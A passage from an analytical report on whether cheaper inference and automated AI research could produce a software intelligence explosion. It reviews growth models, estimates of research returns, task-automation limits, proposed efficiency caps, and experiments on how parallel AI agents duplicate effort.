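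The split of spending would be especially useful because it would show whether developers are moving money from staff to agents. It wouldn't show how many agents the money pays for. For that, a developer would also have to report how much output its chips produce when running the same model at the same context length on two dates. Together with the number of chips assigned to research agents, this would separate cheaper inference from the other causes.

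METR (2026) has proposed measuring agents' ability on optimization problems in a way that takes spending into account. This suits research on inference, where an agent with a larger budget can nearly always find a little more speed. METR developed the measure partly because reports of what agents have achieved are biased toward successes, and because faster progress becomes visible only after a new model has the improved abilities.

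Pretraining loss, a measure that OpenAI and Anthropic have recently discussed, would not capture cheaper inference. It shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, before it learns to act as an assistant. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to go past certain levels of loss and other measurements until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026) responded on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. A serving optimization doesn't change the loss of the model it speeds up, so a developer could stay within a limit on loss while its number of research agents doubled.

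## Growth models of the loop: whether a larger AI workforce pays for its own growth

No developer has published a case of one round of inference savings leading to the next, so the argument over whether the loop compounds rests mostly on growth models. Economists built these models to explain why it takes more and more researchers to keep a technology improving at the same rate. In AI, an efficiency gain enlarges the workforce but also uses up one of the easier ideas, and the models are used to compare these two effects.

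### The growth equation

Chan and colleagues use the standard form:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of the software, here its inference efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. E is the research workforce, measured in researcher-equivalents. The exponent λ is the duplication parameter. If λ is 1, doubling the workforce doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the workforce makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, because the extra workers partly repeat each other's work.

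β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were 0, a constant workforce could raise efficiency by the same percentage every month forever. If β is 1, the same workforce adds the same absolute amount each month, which is a smaller and smaller percentage of the total.

Once AI does all the research, E depends on A. The chips are fixed, so doubling inference efficiency doubles the number of copies, and E is proportional to A. Putting this into the equation gives the growth rate of efficiency, where c is a constant:

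(1/A) × dA/dt = c × A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of efficiency therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because the workforce is larger, and divides it by 2^β, because new ideas are harder to find. Growth speeds up only if λ is larger than β, meaning r = λ/β is above 1.

The toy model in which AI researchers write papers is a special case with λ equal to 1. When each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, β is 0.58 and r is 1.7. When it takes three times as many, β is 1.58 and r is 0.63.

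The condition applies only to full automation. If some tasks still need people, doubling the copies doesn't double E, and r above 1 isn't enough. Chan and colleagues, citing *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, write that the productivity gains from AI haven't reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching it. The equation also leaves out experiment compute. Whitfill and Wu fitted two versions of the model to data and got conflicting results on whether research labor can replace it.

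### Two worked cases

For their main calculation, Chan and colleagues average estimates from three fields of AI research, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long. They assume that the first takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency. For growth to become ten times as fast, efficiency has to double about 8.5 times. They round this up to nine doublings, which take:

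4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, AI would make a year's worth of progress at today's pace in about five weeks.

If λ − β is −0.2 (for example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.8), each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last, because 2^0.2 is about 1.15.

| Size of the AI workforce | Time to reach it if λ − β = 0.39 | Time to reach it if λ − β = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times the original | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
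| 8 times | 11 months | 16 months |
| 32 times | 14 months | 30 months |
| 128 times | 16 months | 50 months |
| 512 times | 17 months | 75 months |

In the slowing case the workforce grows 512-fold but takes more than six years to do so, and its growth rate ends at less than a third of its starting value. A slowing loop can still produce large gains if it starts fast. Eth and Davidson describe a case where r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but efficiency rises about 30-fold in the first year.

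The 17-month figure depends heavily on its inputs. It is based on a doubling time of 4.5 months, which is for training. If the first doubling takes seven months, as the price-based estimate from Gundlach and colleagues suggests for inference, the tenfold speed-up takes about 27 months.

The value of λ is a bigger problem. At 1.40, doubling the workforce would make progress 2.6 times as fast, as if the extra researchers made each other more productive instead of duplicating work. Tadepalli's version of the model doesn't allow λ above 1. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, uses 0.6. With the same r and λ at 0.6, β is 0.43 and each doubling takes 89% as long as the last. The tenfold speed-up would then take about three years and 20 doublings, so efficiency would have to rise a millionfold instead of about 360-fold.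 So r determines whether growth speeds up, but two loops with the same r can differ greatly in how much efficiency they have to gain before an explosion becomes noticeable.

### Estimates of r

Nobody has observed a fully automated workforce doing AI research, so researchers estimate r from the human workforce. Over a period of steady growth, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubles 1.4 times while the number of researchers doubles once, r is 1.4.

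That figure comes from an Epoch AI analysis of image recognition, which Davidson and Houlden consider the best data. Between 2012 and 2022, the computing needed to train a system to a given accuracy halved about every nine months. Comparing this with the number of researchers in the field gave a median r of 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson also list Epoch AI's central estimates for other kinds of software: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. They guess that r for AI software as a whole is between 1 and 4, because these figures leave out new abilities and improvements made after the main training run. They lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 when hardware is held fixed.

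Davidson and Houlden start from the same 1.4 and correct it step by step:

| Correction | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting value from image recognition | 1.4 |
| Better training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't look for algorithms that need more hardware | 1.7 |
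| Returns fall as software improves between now and 2030 | 1.2 |

Their range is 0.4 to 3.6. The result is close to the starting value only because large corrections in both directions nearly cancel, and several of those corrections are rough judgments. A moderate change to any one of them could move r to the other side of 1.

The values that Chan and colleagues average come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), who measured research effort by counting the people who published papers in each field. According to Tadepalli's comparison of published estimates, Ho and Whitfill found an r of 1.89 for language models (interval 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for image recognition (interval 0.73 to 2.09). Their interval for reinforcement learning is 0.38 to 2.71. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1.

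Chan and colleagues point out that counting authors can bias r in either direction. A narrow count misses people in neighboring fields whose ideas helped, while a broad one includes people who did not contribute to the progress. If the miscounted group grew faster or slower than the rest, the estimate will be wrong. Economists have also tested these models mainly on growth of a few percent a year, far slower than that of a workforce that doubles every few months.

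### Training efficiency as a substitute

All the main estimates above measure the computing needed to train a system, but the number of copies depends on the computing needed to run one. If r were 1.9 for training but well below 1 for inference, which is possible, the workforce would grow more and more slowly even while training efficiency improved faster and faster.

There is some evidence that training and inference efficiency improve together. Eth and Davidson cite OpenAI measurements of image recognition systems. The computing needed to run a system of fixed accuracy fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017, a doubling of efficiency every 15 months. The computing needed to train one fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, a doubling every 16 months. But these were small systems that processed one image at a time. Much of the saving in serving a research agent comes from handling its long context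 more efficiently, and those systems had no long context to handle.

In an appendix, Davidson and Houlden estimate r for running costs alone. They reason that making training four times as efficient makes a model of the same ability two to four times cheaper to run, because part of the gain comes from training a smaller model on more text. They therefore lower r from 1.4 to about 1, then raise it to between 1 and 2 to account for techniques missing from their data, including quantization, distillation and caching.

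This estimate leaves out the downward corrections they made to their main estimate, where correcting for experiment compute and fixed hardware reduced r from 4 to 1.7. The same proportional reduction here would leave r between about 0.4 and 0.8, and the loop would slow down. That reduction may be too large, since a better kernel doesn't require a larger training run and may not require large experiments either. But even a reduction half as large on a logarithmic scale would put r between about 0.7 and 1.3.

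Tadepalli comes closest to a direct estimate. In this calibration, efficiency grows 2.51-fold a year and the staff of leading AI companies 2.36-fold:

r = log(2.51) / log(2.36) = 1.07

The 95% interval for r is 0.45 to 2.52, and r is above 1 in 56% of simulations. The 56% reflects the spread of the published evidence, and Tadepalli warns against reading the simulations as a probability that AI progress will explode.

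Even this estimate is only partly about inference, because its growth rate for efficiency combines Gundlach and colleagues' price-based figure with three estimates of training efficiency. The price-based figure alone, 3.22-fold a year, would give an r of 1.36. The ends of its 90% interval, 1.54-fold and 6.75-fold a year, would give r values of 0.5 and 2.2.

The two halves of the ratio also don't match well. The staff figures start in late 2022 and rely heavily on OpenAI, while the prices run from April 2024 to November 2025 and are for open-weight models, mostly from other companies. A better estimate would compare one developer's effort on inference with the savings that effort produced. Without such data, estimates of r for this loop range from about a half to a little over 2, which is only weak evidence about whether r is above or below 1.

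### The effect of growing compute

In all of these periods, researchers also had more computing power every year, so some of the progress credited to them in these estimates may have come from the chips. If efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers, but half of those gains came from algorithms that work well only in larger training runs, r on fixed hardware would be 0.7. Chan and colleagues agree that crediting researchers with gains that depend on hardware makes r look higher than it would be in a loop without new chips.

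The correction could be very large, because most of the gains that Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues reconstructed depend on larger training runs. Tadepalli calculates that the other gains raised training efficiency by only about 9% a year. Given the same growth in staff, r would be 0.1.

An r of 0.1 is probably too low for inference, because the experiments behind it tested training methods, not serving optimizations. Most estimates also leave out improvements made to a model after its main training run, so the true r could be higher.

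### The limits of efficiency

Even if r is above 1 now, it has to fall below 1 eventually. A fixed set of chips can do only a finite amount of useful work, and near that limit more research brings almost no further gain. The equation has no such limit, and with λ − β at 0.39, its shrinking doubling times add up to about 19 months, at which point efficiency would be infinite. The equation must stop working before that point, which comes only two months after growth has become ten times as fast.

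Davidson and Houlden guess that when AI first automates all AI research, software will still be 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) from its limits. They base this on how efficiently people learn. A human brain does the equivalent of roughly 10^24 calculations while a person grows up, and they assume that the first AI to match expert researchers will take 10^28 to train. The gap is about four orders of magnitude, which they widen to two to six because both numbers are uncertain.

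Davidson and Houlden then add four to ten more orders of magnitude for improvements on human learning itself. An AI could study only relevant material, have better teaching data, and share what it learns directly with other copies. The largest factor, up to 100,000, comes from applying a scaling rule for language models to the brain. By that rule, the brain has far too many connections for the amount it experiences in a lifetime. Multiplying all the high-end guesses gives 14 orders of magnitude, which they cut to ten because some of the gains may overlap. They say the whole estimate involves a fair amount of guesswork.

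In their model, r falls by the same amount with each order of magnitude of gain and reaches 0 at the limit. If r starts at 1.2 and the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away, r drops to 1 after about a sixth of those orders of magnitude, a roughly 70-fold gain. Growth speeds up only slightly before then, with each doubling at the start taking about 97% as long as the last.

Most of the speed in this median case therefore comes from a one-time gain at the moment of full automation, when a sudden increase in research labor makes software progress about eight times as fast as it was between 2020 and 2024. This helps explain why Davidson and Houlden give a probability of about 60% that software alone will compress more than three years of AI progress into one, but only about 20% for more than ten years. They say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

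Inference may stop getting cheaper long before its cost has fallen by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden's range describes how much more ability developers could get from a fixed amount of training, not how much cheaper it could become to run a model of fixed ability.

Figures for current systems give a rough ceiling on how much serving optimizations can increase output. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's chips reach 5% to 30% of their top speed, so using them perfectly would produce 3 to 20 times as much output. Going from 4 bits per weight to 1 would increase output by at most another factor of four. Together these gains are at most 80-fold, or a little over six doublings, and they overlap because smaller weights are one way to keep processors busy. But even with the favorable numbers from Chan and colleagues, it takes 8.5 doublings for growth to become ten times as fast.

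The remaining savings would have to come from models that need fewer calculations for the same work, because they are smaller or use shorter reasoning. Developers usually have to train such models. A loop that relied only on serving optimizations would probably run out of them before producing a tenfold speed-up.

### The time each round takes

The growth equation also assumes that every small gain enlarges the workforce at once, but agents must find, test and deploy an improvement before more copies can run. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord calls the length of one such round the generation time and argues that it determines whether runaway growth is possible.

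Ord points out that if every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so efficiency can't become infinite by that date, however high r is. Growth can still be faster than exponential. In the equation, by contrast, efficiency heads toward infinity at a fixed point in time when r is above 1.

If rounds shorten quickly enough, efficiency could grow without limit in a finite time, even if each round adds only the same small amount. For example, if the first round takes six months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into one year. But if the second round takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long as the first, and so on, the total time has no upper limit, so efficiency stays finite at any given date.

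A minimum time per round greatly changes the case where λ − β is 0.39. If each round doubles efficiency and takes at least a month, the first six doublings shorten as before, over about 15 months, and each later one takes a month. Progress then levels off at 4.5 times its initial speed, whereas without the minimum it would become infinite four months later. Even so, the workforce would grow about 4,000-fold a year until efficiency approached its limits.

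Eth and Davidson had considered this obstacle and thought developers could get around it. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, for example, a developer can use part of the gain to make the next training run a third as long and the rest to train a better model. When Davidson and Houlden added this trade-off to their simulations, the results barely changed. Ord accepts that training runs could become much shorter, but expects them to reach a minimum length that further research can't reduce. Davidson and Houlden's results concern the first few years of progress, so they don't conflict with Ord's argument about what happens later.

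Ord expects efficiency to grow exponentially at first, at the speed of human research. The growth rate then rises as AI takes over more of each round and shortens it. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, efficiency grows exponentially again, at a much higher rate, and finally levels off as it nears its limits. So a developer could see its growth rate rise month after month without being on a path to runaway growth. Ord concludes that nobody can confirm or rule out an explosion from the returns over a limited period without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, and suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times.

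Ord also points out that a model in which A stands for efficiency describes a "labour explosion", not an intelligence explosion, because the AI researchers become more numerous but not smarter. Such a model may understate what AI could do, since the researchers could also work on making themselves more capable.

A round of work on inference can take minutes, when an agent tests a new kernel, or weeks to months, when a developer has to train a smaller model. Ord expects the shortest loops to run out of improvements soonest if the rest of the system stays the same, because each covers only a small part of what makes AI good at research. If so, inference would get cheaper quickly at first, through better serving, and then more slowly, because each later round would depend on training a new model.

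## Why more copies may not be enough while some tasks need people

The growth models discussed so far assume that AI does all of the research, but no company has reached that point. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and expects those tasks to become the important bottlenecks. Anthropic's engineers now merge roughly eight times as much code per day as in 2024, according to the company's *When AI builds itself* (2026), and The Decoder reports that human review of this code has already become the bottleneck.

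In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, built a growth model in which some tasks still need people. In this model, more copies speed up research only while AI also keeps learning to do more of the tasks.

### Research as a set of tasks

The standard growth equation represents the workforce as a single number, which implies that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The same objection applies to copies of a model that lacks an important skill.

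Tadepalli's model therefore divides research into many tasks. AI can do a share α of them, and people have to do the rest. L is the number of human researchers, and X is effective AI labor, measured in researcher-equivalents. The only compute in the model is the inference compute that runs the AI researchers, and its amount is fixed, so X grows only when each unit of compute yields more work. This has the same effect as adding AI researchers.

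The tasks complement each other, so extra work on one only partly makes up for too little work on another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily work on one task can replace work on another. When σ is 0, extra work on one task can't make up for any shortfall in another. Nobody has measured σ for AI research, so Tadepalli uses 0.61, a value from an Epoch AI model of the wider economy.

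If the developer assigns people and AI to tasks in the best possible way, its research capacity is:

R = [α^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

This formula holds when α is at most X / (L + X). Above that, capacity is L + X. The table shows results for a human staff of 1, so X = 10 means the AI workforce is ten times as large as the human one. The last column gives the limit for an infinitely large AI workforce.

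| Share of tasks AI can do | X = 10 | X = 20 | X = 1,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 4.8 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 70% | 7.9 | 10.6 | 20.4 | 21.9 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 20.1 | 207 | 367 |

Doubling the number of AI copies raises research capacity by only 11% if AI can do half of the tasks, but by 83% if it can do 90% of them. An optimization that halves the cost of inference can therefore be worth much more to a developer whose models can do more of the research.

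### Why both kinds of progress are necessary

Suppose that inference keeps getting cheaper but AI never learns to do more than half of the tasks. The developer can move all its people to the other half, which then gets twice as much human effort as before. If σ were 0, research capacity could never more than double, just as a server can't become more than twice as fast if half of its work stays as slow as before. With σ at 0.61, the abundant AI work makes up for some of the missing human work, and the ceiling is 5.9. In general, it is:

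ceiling = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

Near the ceiling, more copies add almost nothing. At 50%, going from 10 to 1,000 researcher-equivalents increases capacity by only about a third.

Suppose instead that AI learns new tasks but inference never gets cheaper. With X fixed at 10, raising α from 50% to 90% increases capacity from 4.3 to 11.0, because people can concentrate on fewer tasks. But the same AI workforce has to cover more tasks, so each automated task gets less effort. At about 91%, every task gets the same amount of effort, and capacity reaches 11, the sum of the human and AI workforces. Automating more tasks beyond that doesn't help, because it doesn't add workers. As ideas get harder to find, a workforce of fixed size makes slower and slower progress.

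A software intelligence explosion therefore requires two ratios to be above 1:

efficiency returns = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research input

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth rate of research input)

Efficiency returns are the r from the earlier models, applied to inference. Capability returns are the number of times the ceiling doubles each time cumulative research doubles. In the long run, the lower of these two returns determines whether progress speeds up.

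In Tadepalli's model, the share of tasks that only people can do might fall from 10% to 5% and then to 2.5%, but it never reaches zero. An explosion is still possible because the ceiling rises each time the share shrinks. Whether one happens depends on how fast the share shrinks, which researchers can try to measure today.

### Estimating the two ratios

Tadepalli combines four published estimates of the growth rate of efficiency. The rates are logarithmic, so 1.17 a year means a 3.2-fold improvement each year (the natural logarithm of 3.2 is about 1.17).

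| What the estimate measures | Rate per year | Yearly improvement | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices of open-weight models, without hardware gains | 1.17 | 3.2-fold | 1/2 |
| Computing needed to train language models | 0.99 | 2.7-fold | 1/6 |
| Computing needed to train image recognition | 0.92 | 2.5-fold | 1/6 |
| Training gains that don't depend on scale | 0.09 | 1.1-fold | 1/6 |
| Weighted average | 0.92 | 2.5-fold | |

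The price estimate gets half the weight because it is the only one about inference. Dividing the average by the growth rate of staff at leading AI companies, 0.86 a year, gives 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52), the same as in the estimates of r.

This result is so close to 1 that different weights could put it on the other side. With equal weights on all four estimates, the average would be 0.79 and efficiency returns would be 0.92. But returns may also be much higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Anson Ho, 2026) argues that some analyses of a software intelligence explosion use overly conservative estimates of software progress. It estimates that progress at about tenfold a year, which would give returns of 2.7, though some of that progress may depend on larger training runs.

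Tadepalli estimates capability returns using METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a continuous growth rate of 1.93 a year. Software accounts for about 46% of that growth, and larger training runs account for the rest.

Tadepalli then has to convert longer time horizons into a larger share of tasks. If long tasks make up a large part of research, a doubling of the horizon automates less of it. From the tasks that METR uses for its measurements, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. The human-only share then shrinks at a rate of 1.16 a year, or by about two thirds. This gives capability returns of:

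1.16 / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.45

The 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22. The weakest input is the 60%, which Tadepalli estimates from only 15 tasks that take people more than four hours. If the estimate includes every task over one hour, each doubling automates about 30% of the remaining work, and capability returns fall to about 1.4. METR's tasks also have a clear scope and automatic scoring, unlike decisions about which research direction to pursue. Such decisions could still need people long after AI can do other tasks of the same length.

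Anthropic's data on its own research suggest a lower figure. The company sorted its research and development work into 378 categories but published only overall shares, so Tadepalli couldn't use the data to estimate how difficulty varies between tasks. The overall shares still allow a rough check. The share of work that needed more than high-level supervision fell from 99% in March 2026 to 74% in August, a rate of about 0.70 a year. If software accounts for 46% of this decline as well, capability returns are only about 0.96. The data cover only five months at one company, and work that an AI does under supervision isn't quite the same as a task it can do alone. But the check casts doubt on whether capability is as far above the threshold as the 3.45 suggests.

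### What the 49% means

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the inputs, drawn at random from ranges that reflect the published evidence.

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both ratios above 1 | 49% |
| Only capability returns above 1 | 37% |
| Only efficiency returns above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

Efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80% of the simulations. Tadepalli considers this more robust than the 49% result because it doesn't depend on whether either ratio is above 1. Growth in staff doesn't affect it either, because both ratios are divided by the same figure.

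The growth rate of efficiency matters most to whether an explosion occurs. When the simulations are ranked by how fast efficiency grew, none of the slowest fifth led to an explosion, while 85% of the fastest fifth did. According to Tadepalli, knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs (measured as variance across simulations), while knowing all five other inputs would remove only 24%.

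About 49% of the simulations lead to an intelligence explosion, but that isn't the probability of one, because some of the ranges behind the figure were chosen mostly by convention. Nobody has measured σ, for example, so the simulations treat every value between 0 and 0.83 as equally likely. If the four efficiency estimates had equal weights, efficiency returns would be above 1 in about 42% of simulations instead of 56%, and fewer simulations would lead to an explosion.

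The range for efficiency growth, 0.42 to 2.02 a year, is also narrower than the spread of estimates from its four sources, one of which is 0.09. That low estimate pulls the average down a little, but almost none of the simulations use a value that low. All the simulations also assume that the model is correct.

### Assumptions that could change the result

Within a single task, the model still treats quality and quantity as interchangeable, so an AI that does the task extremely well counts the same as one that does it adequately at a much lower cost. This assumption is more plausible for fixing bugs than for choosing research directions, where a thousand mediocre suggestions may be worth less than one very good one. The objection about Radford and the students therefore also applies within individual tasks. The model also leaves out an explosion driven by AI with better research judgment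 than any person, which is an important possibility in other forecasts.

The model doesn't include experiment compute. Tadepalli describes the paper as a theory of how AI labor could contribute to an explosion, not a full account of computing's role in research. Counting experiment compute as a research input would raise the growth rate of inputs from 0.86 to about 1.15 a year, which would lower efficiency returns to 0.8, below the threshold.

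The staff figures begin in late 2022, but the three training estimates mostly cover progress since 2012. Dividing older progress by recent, much faster hiring probably makes the returns look too low. If research input had grown only as fast as the whole sector's research and engineering staff, about 23% a year, efficiency returns would be above 4. That figure is probably too high for leading companies, but it shows that the estimate depends heavily on who is counted as a researcher.

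In this model, some tasks always need people, so it can't describe fully automated research. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If AI could do every task, the ceiling would disappear, and only the condition on efficiency would remain.

### A model without the efficiency requirement

In July 2026, Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists released *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which comes to a different conclusion about efficiency. Its main feedback loop doesn't need cheaper inference. A more capable model helps researchers find better algorithms, and these make the next model more capable. Progress sustains its own acceleration if:

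returns to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to better algorithms > 1

Cunningham and colleagues set the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives a value of 6.5 for the last term. The middle term then has to be at least 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point has to make research at least 15% or so more productive. One point is the difference between the scores of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, which scores higher.

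The actual gain seems to be smaller than 15% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive at all. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them four times as productive, which is a compounded gain of about 9% per point. At 15% per point, they would be more than nine times as productive.

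Cunningham and colleagues think that even the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and the gain per point has probably been rising. In a short note about the paper, Parker Whitfill and Cunningham of METR (2026) call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Since then, METR has estimated that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. This shows that AI can speed up research considerably while people still do part of it, but it doesn't show that the acceleration sustains itself.

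An appendix adds inference efficiency as a separate loop. Better models find ways to make inference cheaper, and the additional AI labor then helps to improve training. The condition becomes:

strength of the main loop + strength of the inference loop > 1

On the rough numbers above, the main loop has a strength of about 0.6 (9% divided by 15%), so the inference loop would have to add 0.4 to reach 1. Cunningham and colleagues consider the inference loop weak at present. They point to a METR experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but progress nearly stopped once spending reached a few thousand dollars per run. Spending on human labor kept producing improvements for longer, at about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed.

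They also expect progress to come in spurts, because AI helps most with work that is easy to check, such as optimizing inference, and some of this work can yield only limited gains. Once those gains run out, progress depends on the parts of AI development where AI helps less.

In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a strong enough main loop could cause an explosion without cheaper inference, while Tadepalli's model requires efficiency gains. Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions. If a new model does an already automated task better at the same cost, Cunningham and colleagues count that as a capability gain, but Tadepalli counts it as an efficiency gain. The two models are therefore closer than they seem, and neither implies that progress must stop accelerating if serving costs alone stop falling.

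### Capping efficiency

Tadepalli concludes from the model that governments wanting to slow AI progress could prioritize limiting efficiency over limiting capability. A cap would prevent each doubling of cumulative research from more than doubling efficiency. In the model, this rules out a software intelligence explosion, however fast capability improves. At the central estimate, the cap would have to lower efficiency returns by only about 6%.

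The 6% is as uncertain as the estimate behind it. If efficiency returns are 2.52, the top of the interval, the cap would have to lower them by 60%. In 44% of the simulations, returns are already at or below 1, so a cap at that level would change nothing.

The cap would also have to cover much more than serving optimizations, because better work on automated tasks counts as efficiency in this model. A regulator would have to limit how good AI becomes at tasks it can already do, which most people would call a limit on capability. If the cap covered only serving costs, a developer could still get more research from the same chips by training better models.

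Enforcement would be difficult too. A faster kernel is software that a developer can use without telling anyone or lowering its prices. To check compliance, a regulator would need figures on internal efficiency and research effort that no company publishes.

Even a perfectly enforced cap wouldn't stop the AI workforce from growing, because developers can add chips. The model holds the number of chips fixed, but worldwide AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If a developer's chips grew at that rate and the research share stayed the same, it could run more than three times as many copies each year without any efficiency gain.

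Developers may also shift to work the rules still allow. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. The chips allocated to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59% in the following week, but about 85% of the freed capacity went to other models. This was one week at one company, and the restriction had a different purpose, but researchers who can't work on efficiency would probably use their time and chips to advance AI in other ways.

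A cap might also do little in the near term, because Tadepalli's result about the lower ratio applies to the long run. If AI can do half of the tasks and X is 10, doubling the number of copies raises research capacity from 4.3 to 4.8. Teaching AI another tenth of the tasks raises it to 5.9 without adding copies. At that stage, limiting the range of tasks AI can do would slow research much more than limiting efficiency.

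## Whether extra copies add research: duplicated work and scarce experiments

Even if AI could do every research task, a developer that doubled the number of copies probably wouldn't get twice as much research. Some of the new copies would repeat what others were already doing, and all of them would need chips for their experiments.

### Why copies repeat each other

Copies of a model have the same parameters, so if they get the same problem and the same information, they tend to produce the same ideas first. The serving software picks each token with some randomness, but the copies still tend to take similar approaches.

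Suppose there are 100 ideas worth testing, and each copy picks one independently. If every idea is equally likely to be picked, 100 copies test about 63 different ideas and 200 copies test about 87. If 80% of the picks go to the same ten ideas, 100 copies test only about 28 different ideas and 200 copies test about 42. The copies could avoid this duplication by sharing their plans, but that also takes tokens and time.

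Trammell (2026), an economist at Epoch AI, explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* why duplication matters more in research than in manufacturing. A second identical factory doubles output, but a second copy of a paper is worth almost nothing. Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers could eventually train copies to think differently from each other, perhaps more differently than people do, but today's copies are much more alike than the members of a human team.

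### More copies or faster copies

A copy that works twice as fast can try two approaches in the time that two ordinary copies would need to try one each. It can also use what it learned from the first attempt in the second, which copies working side by side can't do. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has a rule of thumb that reflects this advantage:

research output ∝ (cost reduction)^0.7 × (speed increase)^0.3

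If tokens cost half as much and the developer runs twice as many copies at the old speed, research output rises by a factor of 2^0.7, or about 1.62. If the developer instead runs the same number of copies twice as fast, output doubles. The exponent 0.7 is an assumption about how much parallel workers repeat each other's work, like λ in the growth models.

A smaller model is usually faster as well as cheaper. Greenblatt estimates that halving the cost by shrinking the model makes each copy at least 1.26 times as fast, which brings the total gain to about 1.74.

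On the example chip from earlier, 4-bit weights allowed either 31 agents at the old speed or 10 agents at 2.2 times the speed. By Greenblatt's rule, both options multiply research output by about 2.2, even though the 10 fast agents generate 28% fewer tokens. But the rule holds only if the whole job gets faster. If tools take up 60% of an agent's time, as in the TraceLab coding sessions, generating tokens 2.2 times as fast makes the agent only about 1.3 times as fast. The developer would then do better with 31 agents, as long as it has enough chips to run their tools.

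Some evidence suggests that today's agents also make poor use of extra working time. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave one agent the same total budget as four agents that worked separately. The four agents did better on three of the four tasks, which suggests that the single agent's later attempts did not benefit much from its earlier ones. The four agents' average score on a programming contest problem was 21% higher, and their kernel needed 14% fewer processor cycles. On the task closest to AI research, improving the training of a small language model, the results were the same.

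As the single agent's session grew, it made smaller and smaller changes, and on the kernel task about 70% of its turns produced no new solution to test. When Tan and colleagues cleared an agent's memory on the contest problem and kept only its best solution, the agent improved by 4.5% over the next 30 attempts, compared with 1.6% if it continued with its memory intact. Some of the advantage of parallel agents may therefore come from starting fresh, which a single fast copy can also do.

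### Results with up to 100 agents

In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran up to 100 copies of a 27-billion-parameter model on 12 tasks, including GPU kernels, mathematical proofs and machine learning. Each agent worked for 12 hours and could check its score automatically. When the agents worked independently and only the best result counted, 50 agents achieved 81% to 100% of the gain achieved by 100 agents.

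A simple formula explains why the gain levels off:

expected best score = average score + a × standard deviation

The value of a depends only on the number of agents. If scores follow a normal distribution, a is 1.54 for 10 agents, 2.25 for 50 and 2.51 for 100. On a task of classifying nodes in a network, single agents averaged 52.1 points with a standard deviation of 11.8. The formula gives about 79 points for the best of 50 agents and 82 for the best of 100, so the second 50 agents add only about 3 points.

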